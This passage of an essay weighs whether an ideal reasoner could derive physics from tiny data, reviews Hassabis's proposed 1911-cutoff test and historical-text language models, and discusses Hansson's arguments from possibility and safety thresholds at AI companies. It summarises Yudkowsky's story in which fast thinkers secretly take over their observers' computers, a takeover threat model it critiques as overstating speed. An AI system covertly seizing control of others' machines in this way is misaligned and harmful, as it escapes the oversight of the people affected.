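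One of titotal's alternatives, the accelerating spaceship, gives Yudkowsky some support. Einstein began his work on gravity from the idea that someone in a closed room cannot distinguish gravity from the room's acceleration. A reasoner that took the spaceship seriously would have started from the same idea. But it would still have been a long way from Einstein's equations, and nothing in the video would have given it a reason to continue.

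Much of the disagreement is about what "consideration" means. An ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power has every computable theory on its list before it sees the first frame, so the weak version of the claim is almost trivially true for it. Titotal argues against a stronger version, in which the reasoner gives Newton's theory a high probability after three frames and Einstein's a fairly high probability after a single frame showing a blade of grass. That version is probably false, even for an ideal reasoner.

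Neither version is a forecast about a machine people might build. Yudkowsky recognised the difference, and wrote that he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that nobody would ever come close to using their data efficiently. He also warned that a bound can be large, since even a supernova's power is bounded.

But his story continues until the humans have secretly taken over the computers of the people who sent the message and begun building tiny machines in their world. This takes half a billion years for the humans and three days for the senders, so the humans are about 60 billion times faster. Drexler's physical estimate for a copied brain was one million times faster. The story makes superior thinking look irresistible partly because its speed advantage is 60,000 times as large as Drexler's estimate.

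Titotal concedes that no real AI would be as short of data as the one in the example. A model that can read libraries and order experiments is much less limited, although it still needs the right observations to choose between theories.

### A model that stops at 1911

Hassabis has proposed a test that would provide far more data, in which a model would have to derive general relativity from older knowledge alone. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would set the knowledge cutoff at 1911 and consider any model that passed to be AGI.

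By 1911, astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit shifts by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Bernhard Riemann had published the geometry that Einstein would later use, and Einstein had published his first ideas about gravity and light. This was enough for Einstein to discover general relativity, so we already know the discovery was possible. The test would show whether a training method can produce a system that makes the same discovery.

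*Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a survey of such work, reports that telling a current model to forget everything after 1911 does not reliably remove its later knowledge. Developers have to train a new model on old text, which is scarce. Talkie, one of the largest such models, has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. Its cutoff is 15 years after Einstein finished general relativity, so it is unsuitable for Hassabis's test.

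*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the right date. Its model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion weights and a training set of only 54 billion tokens. Chinchilla learned from 26 times as many. Under the scaling law DeepMind fitted to modern text, limited data would add about 0.41 to TypewriterLM's prediction error if it read each token once, compared with 0.16 for Chinchilla.

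Modern knowledge can also leak in. Talkie's developers avoided the newest software for reading scanned pages, because it can insert modern facts into old documents. Luo and colleagues taught their model to follow instructions using only vocabulary from historical sources.

Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, tested how well language models represent the years from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when scored on the probability they assigned to the right answers, but they could not compete with commercial models when they had to write their own. A physicist needs to write answers, and at present the only models that do this well have already been trained on Einstein's work.

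None of these three papers reports that a model has derived general relativity. If TypewriterLM failed, the reason might be its size or the shortage of text, so the failure would be weak evidence about larger models. A success would be much more informative, provided the developers could rule out a leak, such as a modern editor's preface in a scanned book. Even then, it would not show what a model could do with three frames of video, because TypewriterLM would have had the scientific record of 1911 to work from.

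### When a possibility is enough to act on

People sometimes have to act before anyone can estimate a probability. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, studies arguments that go from "this could lead to disaster" to "we should not do it", and takes some of them seriously. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone warns him that it might be loaded. There is no reason to think it is, but he should still stop, because he loses nothing by doing so.

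Hansson proposes two tests for harder cases. The first is to look for an opposite effect that is at least as plausible and important. AI could lead to human extinction, but it could also help prevent it, for example by speeding up vaccine development. The second is to check whether something equally bad is just as plausible without the technology. Humanity could die out in a pandemic even if nobody built another AI. If people know only that all these outcomes are possible, the possibility of an AI disaster is not enough to decide whether to build AI.

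An argument from possibility needs evidence that makes one outcome more plausible than its rivals. Hansson mentions features that make an uncertain danger more serious, such as novelty, effects without limits in space or time, and interference with complex systems in balance. Advanced AI plausibly has all of these, which is a good reason to study it closely. Hansson's later five-step procedure, in *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies* (2011), includes a scientific evaluation that may make an argument from possibility more specific or refute it.

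Whether a precaution is worthwhile also depends on how much it sacrifices. Giving up AI altogether would sacrifice large benefits, unlike putting down the pistol. Precautions that sacrifice less can be worthwhile even when an accident is unlikely. For example, a $1 million safeguard that would prevent a $50 million accident is worth buying if the chance of that accident exceeds 2%.

Anthropic has acted on an expectation of this kind. Its safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

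A possibility proof would have been a poor trigger for such a policy, because it would have applied just as well ten years earlier. But waiting for observations can mean that safeguards arrive late. Suppose safeguards take six months to build and the relevant ability doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizon now does. If a company starts work on the day it observes that its systems have reached a threshold, they will be at about 3.2 times that threshold when the safeguards are ready.

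The disadvantage of expectations is that they are harder for outsiders to check than measurements. A company that wanted to avoid the cost of safeguards could forecast slower progress. METR needed 11 weeks to investigate how much Anthropic's progress had already accelerated, and a forecast of the next year's progress would be harder to check.
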